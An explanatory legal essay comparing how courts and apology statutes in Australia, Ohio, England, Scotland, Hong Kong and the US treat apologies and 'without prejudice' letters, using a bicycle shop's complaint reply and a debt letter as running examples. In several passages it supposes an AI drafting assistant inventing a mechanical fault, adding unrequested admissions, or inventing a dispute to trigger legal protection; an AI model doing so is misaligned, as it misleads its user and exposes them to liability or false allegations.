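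Justice Kirby, the other dissenter, relied on the apologies more heavily. He accepted that they did not establish negligence by themselves and that Dovuro had made them defensively and out of self-interest. But in his view, Dovuro had made them voluntarily, unlike the answers Glass had in mind, and they supported the growers' case alongside the other evidence. Kirby also quoted a letter in which Keith White, who had a major indirect interest in Dovuro, wrote that the short time-frame and strong demand "may have resulted in inadequate quality control checks". Tapp received a copy and never distanced himself from it. Kirby did not want importers to think they could act imprudently and then "shed crocodile tears afterwards".

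White's sentence is closer to "I was going too fast" than anything Tapp or Rath wrote, though the word "may" weakens it. Gummow did not discuss it.

The judges largely agreed that Dovuro had commercial reasons to apologise, but differed on how much this mattered. According to AILA's *NZ fails on apology law*, a report of an insurance-law conference, one speaker thought that apologising for a faulty product could benefit a company and prevent later trouble. Gleeson and Gyles both recognised that such a motive makes an apology weaker evidence of fault, but neither set aside the finding of negligence. Arguing that an apology was commercially motivated is also awkward for the sender, because the bicycle shop's owner would have to tell a judge that he wrote the apology to keep a customer and did not mean it literally.

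The majority seems to have had the better argument on these facts. Nobody disputed what was in the bags or that Dovuro had not told the growers. The judges had to decide what a reasonable seed company would have foreseen before the state acted. The apologies were written after the alarm had begun, so they are weak evidence of what the managers could have known in April.

### Sorting the shop's three sentences

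The bicycle shop's dispute is different because nobody has established the central fact, which is the state of the brakes when the customer collected the bicycle. An admission could supply that fact, whereas Dovuro's managers could add little to the known facts except their opinion of them.

A shop that says "We are sorry you were hurt" concedes even less than a driver who tells his passenger "I let you down". The shop expresses only sympathy, while the driver suggests that he failed his passenger in some way.

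"We take full responsibility" is similar to "I let you down" and to Rath's "duty of care". An Australian judge who followed Gummow would probably give the phrase little weight as proof of negligence, because the owner is not a lawyer, does not say what the shop did, and would like to keep his customer. The promise to "cover your costs" is a separate matter, since none of the apologies the High Court quoted included an offer of money.

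"We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" is the same kind of admission as "I was going too fast". A mechanic can recognise a loose cable without knowing the law, so Gummow's objection does not apply. Hayne and Callinan's concern about hindsight would carry little weight either, because the sentence describes what happened in the workshop and does not merely express a wish that things had gone differently.

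The sentence about the cable could do the shop more harm as evidence than "We take full responsibility", even though the latter sounds like the larger concession. Gleeson's example was only an illustration in a dissent, so it does not bind other judges, but it fits Gummow's view that a party can admit the facts from which a court draws its conclusion.

The line between a fact and a legal conclusion is not always sharp. "Too fast" is partly a judgment, and "I was doing 80" would be a more purely factual admission. Gleeson evidently thought that a driver could judge his own speed. A judge might say the same of a bicycle mechanic who wrote, "We did a poor job on your brakes." The mechanic doesn't identify a fault in the bicycle, but he is giving an expert's opinion of his own firm's work without applying a legal standard. Gleeson's reasoning also suggests that the same words could carry more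 weight from someone who knew the law. A solicitor or an insurance claims handler who writes that a client was negligent cannot easily plead ignorance of the standard.

### How far the case protects a sender

Dovuro won narrowly, more than five years after the growers sued and seven years after Tapp's media release. The case went through a seven-day hearing on liability, an appeal, an unsuccessful request for reconsideration and a second appeal. The High Court awarded the company its costs, but such awards seldom cover everything the winner has spent. Six of the eleven judges who considered the claim at the three levels of court thought it should fail, while the other five either found for the growers or left the finding in their favour in place.

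The bicycle shop could not count on Dovuro's main argument, which was that the harm was hard to foresee. Few people would have predicted that the state would prohibit the three weeds, but a loose brake cable is an obvious danger to a rider. If the customer proved that the cable was loose, the owner would have little left to argue about foreseeability.

Courts elsewhere may also treat sweeping phrases differently. The Indiana appeals court did not call the doctor's admission about the standard of care valueless, though a doctor presumably knows more about that standard than a seed manager knows about negligence. In England, if the owner's email counted as a notice under the rules on pre-action admissions, "We take full responsibility" could do the shop more damage than the sentence about the cable.

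Lawyers in Australia still use the case as a guide. Holley Nethercote draw three checks from it: what exactly the apology admits, whether that admission is relevant to the issues in the lawsuit, and whether the court can rely on it when applying the law. On the same point, they cite *Hardie Finance Corporations Pty Ltd v Ahern (No. 3)*, a 2010 decision of the Supreme Court of Western Australia. They cite it only with a "see also" in a footnote, which is weak evidence of how far the later judge followed *Dovuro*.

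None of the High Court judges relied on a statute protecting apologies. The managers had written their apology six years before New South Wales passed its Civil Liability Act 2002. The law firm CBP (2022) explains that under this Act, an apology can include an admission of fault without counting as an admission of liability in civil proceedings.

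## Apology statutes in Ohio, Britain and Hong Kong

New South Wales is one of many places with an apology statute, a law that limits the use of an apology as evidence or as proof of liability. Massachusetts passed the first in 1986, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Reforming the Law of Apologies in Civil Proceedings in England and Wales* (2024), a consultation paper on whether to replace the English statute. Other American states, Canadian provinces, Britain and Hong Kong have since passed their own. These laws differ so much that the same sentence could be inadmissible in one place and the claimant's best evidence in another.

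Some of these laws keep an apology out of evidence altogether, while others let the court read it but limit what it proves. They also differ in how much of an apology they protect. All of them protect expressions of sympathy, and some also protect an acceptance of fault. Hong Kong's law is unusual because it generally protects statements of fact as well. That last difference matters most for the bicycle shop's sentence about the loose brake cable.

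### "I take full responsibility for this"

Ohio's statute, section 2317.43 of the state's Revised Code, applies only to health care. When someone sues over an "unanticipated outcome of medical care", a provider's words or gestures of apology, sympathy or condolence are inadmissible as evidence of an admission. The provider must have addressed them to the patient, a relative or a representative. The law would not protect a bicycle shop in Cleveland, and its customer could try to put all three of the draft's sentences before a jury.

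In 2001 Dr Randall Smith, an Ohio surgeon, told a patient something very close to the shop's "We take full responsibility". He had been removing Jeanette Johnson's gall bladder by keyhole surgery when her bile duct was injured, a known risk of the operation. He switched to open surgery, repaired the duct and later explained to her what had happened. A month afterwards she returned to hospital with complications, and became upset before being transferred to another hospital. Smith took her hand and said, "I take full responsibility for this. Everything will be okay."

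Johnson and her husband sued, arguing that Smith had admitted negligence. According to Court News Ohio's *Evidence of Doctor’s Sympathetic Statement to Patient Barred by ‘Apology Statute’*, the state Supreme Court's public summary, the trial judge heard witnesses describe Smith's words and gestures and decided that he had meant to console her. The judge excluded the statement, and the jury found for Smith. In 2013 all seven justices of the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed that this result should stand.

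The decision, *Estate of Johnson v. Randall Smith*, would be a weak guide for a clinic that wanted to send the same words by email. The justices asked only whether the trial judge had acted unreasonably, arbitrarily or unconscionably, so they might also have upheld a judge who let the words in as evidence. They treated the sentence as comfort and did not decide whether the statute protects a doctor who plainly admits fault. The surgeon's gesture also helped show that he meant to comfort, while a judge reading a clinic's email would have only the text.

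The Johnsons also lost on timing. Smith spoke three years before the statute took effect in September 2004, and the couple first sued in 2002. But they dropped that lawsuit in 2006 and filed a new one in 2007. The court held that the statute covers any lawsuit filed after it took effect, even if the doctor spoke earlier. On that reasoning, the jury might have heard Smith's statement if the couple had not dropped their first lawsuit.

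### Whether an apology includes fault

Ohio's appeal courts disagreed about the question that *Johnson* left open. Relias Media's *Court weighs 'I'm sorry' vs. 'I'm responsible'* reports that the doctor in *Davis v. Wooster Orthopaedics* (2011) argued that "apology", as commonly defined, includes an admission of error. The Ninth District appeal court rejected this argument. It reasoned that the other words in the statute's list, such as "sympathy" and "condolence", do not imply fault, and that the official summary of the bill had described it as protecting a "statement of sympathy". The court also thought that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to protect admissions of liability.

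In 2016 the Twelfth District considered the same word, also looked at the legislative history, and reached the opposite conclusion. Until the Supreme Court settled the matter in September 2017, the same statute protected a doctor's admission of fault in one part of Ohio but not in another.

The case that settled the question arose from the death of Michelle Stewart in 2010, after a suicide attempt in a hospital psychiatric unit. Dr Rodney Vivian, who had admitted her, had ordered staff to check on her every 15 minutes. While she was on life support, he visited her room and spoke to her family. Her husband later sued Vivian and wanted the jury to hear what the doctor had said.

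Writing for the majority in *Stewart v. Vivian*, Justice Kennedy (2017) cited a dictionary that gives, as one definition of "apology", an admission of a wrong together with an expression of regret. The legislature had not limited the statute to "pure" apologies, and the court would not add the word. She held that a protected apology expresses regret for the unexpected outcome and may also acknowledge that the care fell below the proper standard. All seven justices agreed on this point, according to Court News Ohio's *Admissions of Fault when Coupled with Apologies Cannot Be Used in Lawsuits*. Both appeal courts had called the statute ambiguous, but the Supreme Court found that it had only one reasonable meaning.

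The justices split over whether Vivian had apologised. The sister of the patient, Michelle, remembered him asking what the family thought had happened, and then saying that Michelle had told him she would keep trying. Michelle's husband remembered him calling it a terrible situation and saying that she had told him she still wanted to die. Vivian testified that he had said he was sorry. He had earlier said in a deposition that he could not remember his words, and the trial judge found that answer more credible. The judge still treated the visit as an "attempt at commiseration" and excluded everything Vivian had said.

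Five justices let that ruling stand. Chief Justice O'Connor and one colleague objected that the statute protects statements "expressing" sympathy, which does not include a failed attempt to express it. The dissenters seem to have the better argument, since neither relative remembered an apology and they mostly remembered a report of the patient's own words.

That report could have mattered at trial, because it suggested that the doctor knew his patient intended to try again. Kennedy did not discuss whether the statute protects statements of fact. The ruling still kept one out of evidence, so Ohio clinics may have more protection than the court's definition of an apology implies. A clinic would be unwise to rely on that protection, because another trial judge could separate the facts from the sympathy and admit the facts.

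Some other states' statutes deal with fault more directly. Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code protects expressions of sympathy after an accident, but not statements of fault. It isn't limited to health care, so a Californian bicycle shop could keep "We are sorry you were hurt" out of evidence, but not an admission that came with it. Colorado's statute also protects statements of fault, but only in medical care. A doctor's admission of fault would therefore be protected in Denver but not in Los Angeles, and a bicycle shop in Denver could not use the statute.

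### "Of itself" in England and Wales

The shop in the example is English, and the English statute covers every kind of sender but gives much less protection than Ohio's. Under section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or an offer of redress does not "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence or breach of a statutory duty. Unlike the Ohio statute, it does not make anything inadmissible. The customer can show the judge the whole email, and the two sides then argue about what the judge may conclude from it.

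A lawyer could read "of itself" in two ways. On the narrower reading, the act of apologising proves nothing, but the judge can use whatever the apology says. "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" would then be evidence that the shop left the cable loose. On the wider reading, an apology can never establish negligence alone, whatever it says. The customer would need other evidence, such as an engineer's report on the brakes, which the apology could then support.

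The narrower reading fits better with judge-made common law. Under it, according to the Ministry of Justice, an apology is not necessarily an admission of liability, but a claimant can rely on an apology that clearly accepts fault. The ministry was not aware of any significant case about section 2, so there is little evidence of which reading a judge would choose.

If the narrower reading is right, section 2 changed almost nothing, and the government may have intended that. Williams (2024), in *Government Update on Apologies in Abuse Claims*, a note for the law firm Keoghs, quotes an official statement that the section was "intended to reflect the existing law". It was meant to reassure businesses and insurers who thought that any apology would automatically make them liable. On this reading, an owner who has heard that "apologies don't count in England" has heard an overstatement, because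 the section only confirms that an apology does not automatically create liability.

Section 2 helps the shop a little with the third sentence of its email. "We will cover your costs" is an offer of redress, so it does not by itself admit negligence, although the customer might still try to hold the shop to the promise. "We take full responsibility" is harder to bring within section 2. It offers nothing, and a judge might not call it an apology because it expresses no regret. The Act does not define "apology". Section 2 also does not mention the newer rules on pre-action admissions. If the email counted as a notice under those rules, the customer would be relying on an admission of her case and would not need to argue that an apology amounts to one.

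Section 2 also names only negligence and breach of statutory duty. The customer paid for her service, so she might sue for breach of contract instead. According to the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), the government said in 2020 that the section's focus on two kinds of claim was "not intended to suggest" that the section was irrelevant to others. However, a judge would have to apply the words Parliament passed.

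IICSA was concerned about vicarious liability, which makes one person or organisation legally responsible for another's wrongdoing, such as an employer for an employee's. Survivors of child abuse often sue institutions on this basis, but section 2 does not mention it. Some institutions held back apologies because they were unsure whether the section applied. In 2019 the inquiry asked the government to amend the Act. The same uncertainty could arise for a bicycle shop if the customer claimed that the owner was liable for a careless mechanic. However, she would then be alleging negligence by the mechanic, which is closer to the section's wording.

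### The same email in Dumfries or Belfast

The Apologies (Scotland) Act 2016 goes further than the English section because it keeps an apology out of evidence. Under section 1, an apology made outside the proceedings is "not admissible as evidence of anything relevant to the determination of liability". The other side also cannot use it in any other way to the prejudice of the person who made it. The Act covers civil proceedings in general, with exceptions that include defamation claims and public inquiries. Inquiries are excepted because they have to find out what happened, and an apology may help them do so.

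It is difficult to decide where the apology ends. Section 3 defines an apology as any statement that "indicates that the person is sorry about, or regrets, an act, omission or outcome". "We are sorry you were hurt" clearly qualifies because it expresses regret about an outcome. Read literally, the definition also covers "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose", because leaving a cable loose is an act or an omission.

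Some read the definition more narrowly. An academic who replied to the English consultation said that it excludes statements of both fact and fault, according to the government's response, the Ministry of Justice's *Reforming the Law of Apologies in Civil Proceedings in England and Wales* (2025). Other respondents said the definition does not mention responsibility. The customer's solicitor could therefore argue that the judge should remove "We are sorry" and keep "we left the brake cable loose". There seems to be little Scottish experience to settle the argument. Some respondents said there was little or no evidence that anyone had used the Act, and the Scottish Government acknowledged that the Act's impact had been low.

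Under this definition, small changes of wording matter. An assistant might split the sentence and write, "We left your brake cable loose. We are so sorry." The email sounds just as warm, but the first sentence now states a fact without expressing regret, so the solicitor has a better argument for using it. "We take full responsibility" has the same weakness, because it accepts blame without saying the shop is sorry.

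Scottish law expressly treats an undertaking to look into what happened, with a view to preventing a recurrence, as part of a protected apology. Warm replies often include such an undertaking. The protection should ease the concern about hindsight that two judges raised in *Dovuro*. A shop in Dumfries could write "We are sorry you were hurt, and we will review how we check brakes so that this cannot happen again" with less worry that the promise of a review would count against it.

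Northern Ireland has no legislation on the use of apologies in civil cases. A chain with branches in Carlisle, Dumfries and Belfast would therefore send its standard complaint reply under three different sets of rules. In its reply to the consultation, one organisation on the defendants' side said similar legislation in Scotland and England would be very helpful to companies operating across the United Kingdom.

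### Thirty-six replies

The Ministry of Justice ran its consultation from April to June 2024, asking among other things whether England and Wales should copy the Scottish Act. It received 36 replies, mostly from groups that bring or defend claims, professional bodies, charities and academics. Every respondent thought apologies in civil disputes were a good thing, and most wanted some change to the law.

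Respondents could say very little about how the existing law works. More than 40% offered no data on how widely people use section 2. Lawyers for claimants reported that they had never received an apology that referred to it. One professional body surveyed its specialists in civil and personal injury cases but got very few answers. Of those who answered, 29% had given or received an apology in civil proceedings during the previous year. That figure is of little use for judging section 2, since people can apologise without having heard of it. The low response might mean that few members knew the law, as the ministry suggests, or only that few wanted to fill in a survey.

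Two respondents concluded that the government should find out why the current law was not working before it wrote another. Others warned that, under a stronger law, a claimant might take a detailed apology as an acceptance of blame and then discover that she could not use it in court. Some thought this could leave her angrier than if she had received no apology. Another concern was that protection would encourage tactical apologies from organisations that intended to deny everything later.

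The government chose what it called "modest reforms". According to the Ministry of Justice, new legislation will define an apology, make clear that the law covers vicarious liability, and exclude some kinds of case, such as defamation. It will not be retrospective, so a shop owner who sends an email under the present law should not expect a later Act to protect it. Some respondents pointed out that the drafters would have to say whether the date of the apology or the date of the accident counts. Ohio's law, by contrast, protected words the surgeon had spoken before it existed.

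The ministry hopes that a definition will reduce uncertainty about how an apology differs from an admission of liability. This suggests that it wants to keep the two separate, which would leave an apology that accepts fault unprotected, but its response contains no wording that settles the point. Solicitors Journal's *Sorry seems to be the hardest word* predicts that the distinction will face scrutiny in individual cases whatever the legislation says.

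Reform needs an Act of Parliament, and the ministry promised one "when parliamentary time allows". A government announcement, *New reforms to support victims of child sexual abuse*, said only that the change would come "in due course". *Tackling Child Sexual Abuse*, a 2025 progress update, still listed reform of the law of apologies among the government's commitments, next to the removal of the three-year time limit on survivors' claims.

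Legislation has since covered the time limit but, it seems, not the apology reform. A government factsheet from May 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes six measures that carry out the inquiry's recommendations, and none of them concerns apologies. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which set out the government's plans for the next session of Parliament, includes a Courts Modernisation Bill but presents it as a criminal justice reform. No apologies bill appears to have followed by early October 2026, so section 2 remains the law for an English shop.

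### Hong Kong and the loose cable

Hong Kong's legislature went much further in its Apology Ordinance of 2017. As the Ministry of Justice explains it, an apology there does not count as an admission of fault or liability even if it contains one, and the other side cannot use the admission as evidence against the person who apologised. The same usually applies to statements of fact in the apology. If the shop were in Hong Kong, a court hearing a civil case would probably not admit "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" as evidence against it, including the made-up detail about the cable.

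Despite the protection for facts, the judge or other decision-maker may admit a statement of fact in exceptional cases if that is "just and equitable". The decision must take account of the public interest or the interests of the administration of justice. This exception covers only facts, so it would not by itself let the customer rely on "We take full responsibility" as an admission of fault.

Suppose that the shop had kept the bicycle, repaired the brakes and thrown away the old parts. No one could then examine the cable, and the email might be the only evidence of its condition. The customer could reasonably argue that excluding the email would be unjust. If the bicycle were still in her garage, untouched since the accident, the judge could more easily tell her to have it inspected. The exception is therefore most likely to help a claimant when the admission matters most, which is also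 when an invented fact would do the sender the most damage.

Hong Kong's lawmakers wanted people to apologise fully without fear, and thought a narrower law would not do enough to encourage settlement. The Ministry of Justice objected that if the court cannot use facts the defendant has conceded in an apology, the claimant has to prove them, which costs money she may not get back. The bicycle customer might have to pay an engineer to establish something the shop had told her in writing. The ministry also thought a law this broad could require changes to the rules on time limits and on the steps people take before suing. It said from the outset that it was not inclined to adopt the Hong Kong model.

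The wide rule would help a shop owner whose assistant has invented a mechanical fault in an email, though, because the court would usually decide the case on other evidence. The customer would still believe the claim, and the shop would still have to explain why it was untrue.

### The three sentences under six laws

The table assumes that the law in question covers the sender of each sentence. The shop has no protection in Ohio, so the Ohio entries assume that a clinic wrote something equivalent. "Kept out" means the other side cannot use the words to prove liability, and "usable" means the apology statute does not prevent that use.

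| Law | Who is covered | Which proceedings | Sympathy: "We are sorry you were hurt" | Fault: "We take full responsibility" | Facts: "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, Revised Code 2317.43 | Health-care providers only | Civil claims over an unexpected outcome of medical care | Kept out | Kept out if it is part of an apology or comfort | Unclear, though *Stewart* kept out some factual remarks |
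| England and Wales, Compensation Act 2006, section 2 | Any sender | Negligence and breach of statutory duty; other claims uncertain | The court may read it, but it is not of itself an admission | Usable | Usable, at least alongside other evidence |
| Scotland, Apologies (Scotland) Act 2016 | Any sender | Civil, with exceptions such as defamation and public inquiries | Kept out | Doubtful, because it expresses no regret | Disputed |
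| Hong Kong, Apology Ordinance | Any sender | Civil | Kept out | Kept out if it is part of an apology | Usually kept out, but a judge may admit the fact in an exceptional case |
| New South Wales, Civil Liability Act 2002 | Any sender | Civil, with exceptions such as intentional harm and sexual assault | Kept out | Kept out if it is part of an apology | Unclear for the fact, though the apology may admit fault |
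| British Columbia, Apology Act | Any sender | Civil; the Act also protects insurance cover | Kept out | Kept out if it is part of an apology | Unclear for the fact, though the apology may admit fault |

The statutes protect the sentence about the cable least reliably, and *Dovuro* suggests it is also the most likely to hurt the shop. "We are sorry you were hurt" is safe under all of these statutes and would do little harm even in Northern Ireland, which has no apology statute.

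### What an assistant would have to know

An assistant that adds an admission to a draft cannot assume that one of these laws will protect the sender. The owner's request, "Reply, make it warm, say we're looking into it", doesn't include his location. The customer's demand for £1,400 suggests that the owner is in the United Kingdom, but three sets of rules could apply there, and the one that would help him most is in force only in Scotland.

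The legal effect of an apology can depend on the sender's trade and the type of claim, as well as the place. If a physiotherapist and a bicycle mechanic in Ohio sent identical emails, only the physiotherapist might be able to keep hers from the jury. Section 2 mentions negligence claims but not contract claims, and an English business owner could face either. The customer chooses which to bring, and may not choose until long after the owner has replied.

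A customer may also choose where to sue. Courts generally apply their own rules of evidence, so a Hong Kong company that sells a bicycle to a customer in Leeds should not expect the Ordinance to protect its apology if the customer can sue in England. When it writes the apology, the company might reasonably think of itself as a Hong Kong business answering an email in Hong Kong.

A model's general information about apology laws could make matters worse. An article about *Davis* would have fairly described one Ohio court's position in 2011, but it has been wrong about the state's law since 2017. English law may change in the other direction if Parliament passes the promised Act. It is true that "many jurisdictions protect apologies", but a model that has learned only this could still badly mislead the owner, because many of those laws cover only doctors, only sympathy, or only some kinds of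 claim.

Even if an assistant describes the law correctly, a later edit may remove the protection the law gives. For example, a Hong Kong shop's first draft might say, "We are sorry we left the brake cable loose", and the owner might ask for something more professional. The assistant might return "Our inspection identified a loose brake cable", followed by a refund offer and a polite closing line. Because this version states the fact without the apology, a judge may find no apology for the Ordinance to protect. The shop also now claims to have carried out an inspection, which the first draft did not mention.

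## The debtor's letters and "without prejudice": Bradford & Bingley v Rashid

An apology statute helps the sender of a conciliatory email only if the email contains an apology. The "without prejudice" rule in English law protects genuine attempts to settle a dispute, keeping them out of evidence along with any facts the writer admits in them. Many people know the rule only as two words to put at the top of a letter, which an AI assistant can add. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, held that the rule did not protect two polite letters from an advice centre to a mortgage lender. As a result, the man the centre was helping lost his only defence to a claim for more than £15,000.

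### "The outstanding balance, owed to you"

In 1989 Mohammed Rashid borrowed £50,300 from Bradford & Bingley to buy a house in Bradford. He fell behind with the payments, and in October 1991 the lender sold the house for £47,000. According to the Court of Appeal's *Bradford & Bingley Plc v Rashid* (2005), he still owed £15,583.62 after the sale. He had made his last payment on 3 January 1991, and the lender had 12 years from that date to sue for the money.

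The lender had trouble finding Rashid. From 1994 it wrote to ask for proposals, suggested that it might waive part of the debt if he paid the rest at once, and threatened to sue. In September 2001 an advice worker at the Manningham Project Advice Centre wrote on his behalf that he could not yet repay "the outstanding balance, owed to you", and might start in 2003 or 2004. Eight days later the worker wrote again, offering about £500 "towards the outstanding amount as a final settlement", which Rashid would have to borrow from friends and family. Neither letter was marked "without prejudice".

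Bradford & Bingley sued in June 2003, five months too late unless something had restarted the time limit. It relied on the two letters as acknowledgments of the debt. An acknowledgment is a statement that the debt is owed, and under the Limitation Act 1980 the time limit restarts from its date. The Act, as quoted in the National Archives' *Rehman v Benfield*, requires the statement to be written and signed but lets an agent make it. If the advice worker's letters counted, the lender had until 2013 to sue.

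All five judges in the House of Lords' *Bradford & Bingley plc v Rashid* (2006) thought that the letters did count as acknowledgments of the debt. An acknowledgment need not state a sum if other evidence can supply it. Lord Hope thought the word "the" in "the outstanding amount" was important because it implied a definite debt that somebody could look up. Lord Hoffmann compared the letters with one from a 1965 case, *Dungate v Dungate*, in which a debtor mentioned "amounts I owe you" and added, "Sorry I cannot do you a cheque yet." The limitation period restarted because he mentioned amounts he owed, not because he apologised.

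The advice worker was in a similar position to a drafting assistant. The lender had not asked for an acknowledgment, and Sir Martin Nourse, in the Court of Appeal, said that if the letters contained one it was "entirely fortuitous". "The outstanding balance" is how people refer to a debt in a civil letter, and an assistant told to "say I can't pay yet, keep it friendly" would probably use the same phrase. The statement was also true, unlike the one about the bicycle shop's loose cable, so checking the draft for invented facts would not have caught it. By writing "the balance you say Mr Rashid owes", the advice worker could have asked for time while conceding much less, though the lender might then have sued sooner.

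The rule about acknowledgments applies to debts and other fixed sums, so in England an apology to the customer with the broken wrist would not restart the time limit on her injury claim.

### Why the rule did not protect him

Rashid argued that the court should not see the letters because they were part of a negotiation. The deputy district judge excluded the second letter but admitted the first, and ordered Rashid to pay £22,127.86 including interest. A circuit judge then excluded both. The Court of Appeal agreed with the circuit judge, reasoning that the law should encourage people to agree on how to repay a debt as much as on whether it exists. The House of Lords restored the deputy district judge's order, for several different reasons.

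Lord Brown reasoned that there had been no dispute. The rule covers attempts to compromise a disputed liability, he said, and Rashid had never questioned that he owed the money or how much. In a phrase Lord Brown borrowed from the lender's barrister, Rashid was "asking for a concession; he was not giving one". Had he been arguing that the lender sold the house too cheaply, the rule might well have protected the letters. The High Court quoted Lord Brown's speech at length in *Midgeley v Oakland Glass Ltd* (2009). Lords Walker and Mance took the same view. Lord Mance added that even an offer of a smaller sum to clear the whole debt would not create a dispute, so Rashid's £500 offer did not bring the letters within the rule.

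Lord Hope drew on Scottish cases in which judges separated a clear admission from the offer around it and let the other side use the admission. In one, *Richardson v Quercus* (1999), building work had damaged a man's flat, and the builders' loss adjusters wrote to him "without prejudice to liability". The court still treated their letter, read with earlier correspondence, as an acknowledgment that kept his claim alive. Lord Hoffmann thought this approach went too far. People negotiate more freely if they don't have to present every fact as hypothetical, and he did not want judges dissecting their letters and conversations afterwards.

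Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the without prejudice rule stops one side from using the other's words to prove that something is true, and that an acknowledgment is not used that way. It restarts the limitation period merely because the debtor wrote it, and the lender must still prove the debt at trial. He also thought it unfair for a debtor to ask for time and then rely on the delay. He gave the example of a barrister who borrowed £1,000 for two months in 1910, was still asking for time in 1915, and pleaded the time limit when the creditor sued.

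His fellow judges shared the concern about fairness but did not accept his solution. Akkouh and Gillett explain in *No prejudice* that three of them rejected it, and that Lord Walker found it complicated and unreal to say that the lender was not relying on the letters as admissions. Three years later the House of Lords refused to adopt it in another case, and the Law Gazette's *Real property* reports that the judges considered the distinction too subtle to apply in practice.

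Lord Brown's reason is therefore the safest guide for someone writing to a creditor, but it awkwardly gives a debtor who frankly accepts the debt less protection than one who disputes it. Akkouh and Gillett predicted that careful lawyers would raise a dispute even where they could not realistically argue it. An assistant drawing on the case might likewise invent a complaint about the sale price to bring a letter within the rule, and the user would then be making a false allegation to avoid an admission.

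### When "without prejudice" works

The without prejudice rule applies only if a dispute already exists when the sender writes. In *Midgeley*, a glass company was trying to collect a firm's debt from a man it believed to be a partner. In July 2003 his solicitors asked for an interest calculation so that he could propose how to settle "the indebtedness". He disputed the claim in mid-August and later said that he had never been a partner. The July letter disclosed no dispute, and "asking for a discount is not a dispute", so the judge let the company use it.

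Under this decision, softening an email can affect whether it is protected as "without prejudice". A blunt draft that says "I was never a partner, but what would you take to drop this?" shows that there is a dispute and seeks a compromise. If an assistant's warmer version leaves out the denial and asks only for a figure, the sender might lose the protection for everything else in the email.

The sender must also be genuinely trying to settle. The rule covers conversations as well as letters, even if no one has started a lawsuit. But an email that only states the sender's position, or complains about the other side's, is not a negotiation.

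The label "without prejudice" is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rule to apply. Lord Griffiths said in a 1989 decision, which the Court of Appeal quotes, that a competent solicitor always uses the label, but that the rule applies without it if the circumstances make clear that the parties were trying to compromise. Lord Hoffmann cited *Re Daintrey*, an 1893 bankruptcy case in which, according to the case digest *Ofulue and Another v Bossert*, a debtor headed a letter "without prejudice" when there was no dispute, and the creditor could still rely on the letter as an act of bankruptcy.

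The judges in *Rashid* disagreed about how much protection the label "without prejudice" gives. Lord Brown thought that labelled letters would generally be protected even where the policy of encouraging settlement did not apply. Lord Mance replied that people cannot extend the rule at will. Akkouh and Gillett expected later courts to prefer Lord Mance's view, but still thought a debtor's lawyer would be foolish to leave the label off a request for concessions.

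The label "without prejudice" does help when there is a real dispute. In the House of Lords' *Ofulue and Another v Bossert* (2009), the occupiers of a London house were contesting the owners' claim for possession. In January 1992 their solicitors sent a letter with that heading, offering to buy the house. The claim lapsed, and when the owners sued again, the surviving occupier said that she had been there long enough to defeat their title. The offer implied that the owners had title, so the letter would have restarted the limitation period. The court refused to let the owners use it. Lord Hope said that a labelled letter written to negotiate a compromise keeps its protection unless the other side shows a good reason to remove it.

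The loser of an English lawsuit often has to pay much of the winner's legal costs, which the judge settles at the end. Even then, the judge cannot consider ordinary "without prejudice" letters, according to the case digest *Use of 'Without Prejudice Save as to Costs'*. If an offer is labelled "without prejudice save as to costs", the judge does not see it until after the main decision, when the sender can use it to show that the other side turned down a sensible sum.

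Judges also make exceptions. They can read the letters to decide whether the parties reached a settlement, since there may be no other way to find out. One side may be able to use the letters to explain a delay in suing. Protection ends if someone abuses it, for example by using a settlement meeting to make an improper threat. As one appeal judge put it, "It is not an abuse of the privilege to tell the truth", so someone who admits in private what they deny in court does not usually lose the protection.

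### Rule 408 in the United States

American federal courts have a written version of the without prejudice rule in Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Neither side may use an offer to compromise, or a statement from compromise negotiations, to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim, or to show that a witness has contradicted himself. The rule does not mention a label, so the words "without prejudice" only help to show what the writer intended.

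Rule 408 also applies only when the validity or amount of the claim is disputed. The drafters' original note says that the rule's policy does not apply when a debtor tries to persuade a creditor to accept less than an "admittedly due" sum. Rashid's offer of £500 fits that description, so Rule 408 would probably not have kept it out of evidence in an American federal court either.

The rule's other limit is that a court may admit settlement statements for purposes other than deciding the validity or amount of the claim, such as showing that a witness is biased or answering an accusation of undue delay. A lender could argue that restarting a time limit is another such purpose, much as Lord Hoffmann did in England. The text of the rule does not settle the point, and the law on acknowledgments differs between states, so an American user's settlement email could still affect the time limit.

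### One email in three versions

Suppose the bicycle shop bought brake pads from an English wholesaler for £4,800, payable by 1 April 2021. About a third of the pads crumbled, and the owner never paid. The time limit for suing over an ordinary contract debt is six years, so the wholesaler has until spring 2027. In October 2026 it asks for its money. The owner tells an assistant, "Reply nicely. A third of those pads were rubbish and we're short of cash. Offer £2,500 to finish it."

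The assistant might produce an open letter, meaning one that either side can show to the court:

> We are so sorry for the delay in paying the outstanding balance. Money is tight at the moment, but we value our relationship with you and could manage £2,500 in full settlement.

The assistant left out the faulty pads, apparently because a complaint would spoil the tone, and added the phrase "the outstanding balance". If the owner signs off with his name, the email probably acknowledges the debt and gives the wholesaler until October 2032 to sue. It also weakens his defence, because the wholesaler's solicitor will ask why he apologised for paying late if he thought the goods were defective.

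The second version is the same email with "Without prejudice" at the top. Its own words still disclose no dispute, so on Lord Mance's view the label adds nothing. The owner would be in a stronger position if he had already complained about the pads, because a judge could read the email in light of that complaint. Otherwise he would need a judge who gave the label as much weight as Lord Brown did. In Scotland, a judge might separate the admission from the offer.

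The third version uses two emails. The first is the offer:

> Without prejudice
>
> You claim £4,800 for brake pads supplied in 2021. We dispute this because about a third of them crumbled in use. To avoid going to court, we offer £2,500 in full and final settlement. The offer is open until 30 November.

This email shows a real dispute about the amount and tries to settle it, so a judge should exclude it from evidence if the talks fail. *Ofulue* suggests that the wholesaler also could not use it to restart the limitation period. If the wholesaler accepts, either side can use the email to prove the agreement. The owner could add "save as to costs", but a claim of this size would normally go through the small-claims procedure, where the winner recovers little of their legal costs.

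The other email is open, and contains nothing about money on offer:

> Open correspondence
>
> Thank you for your email about the 2021 brake pads. We dispute your invoice because about a third of the pads crumbled in use. Please send us your records for that batch.

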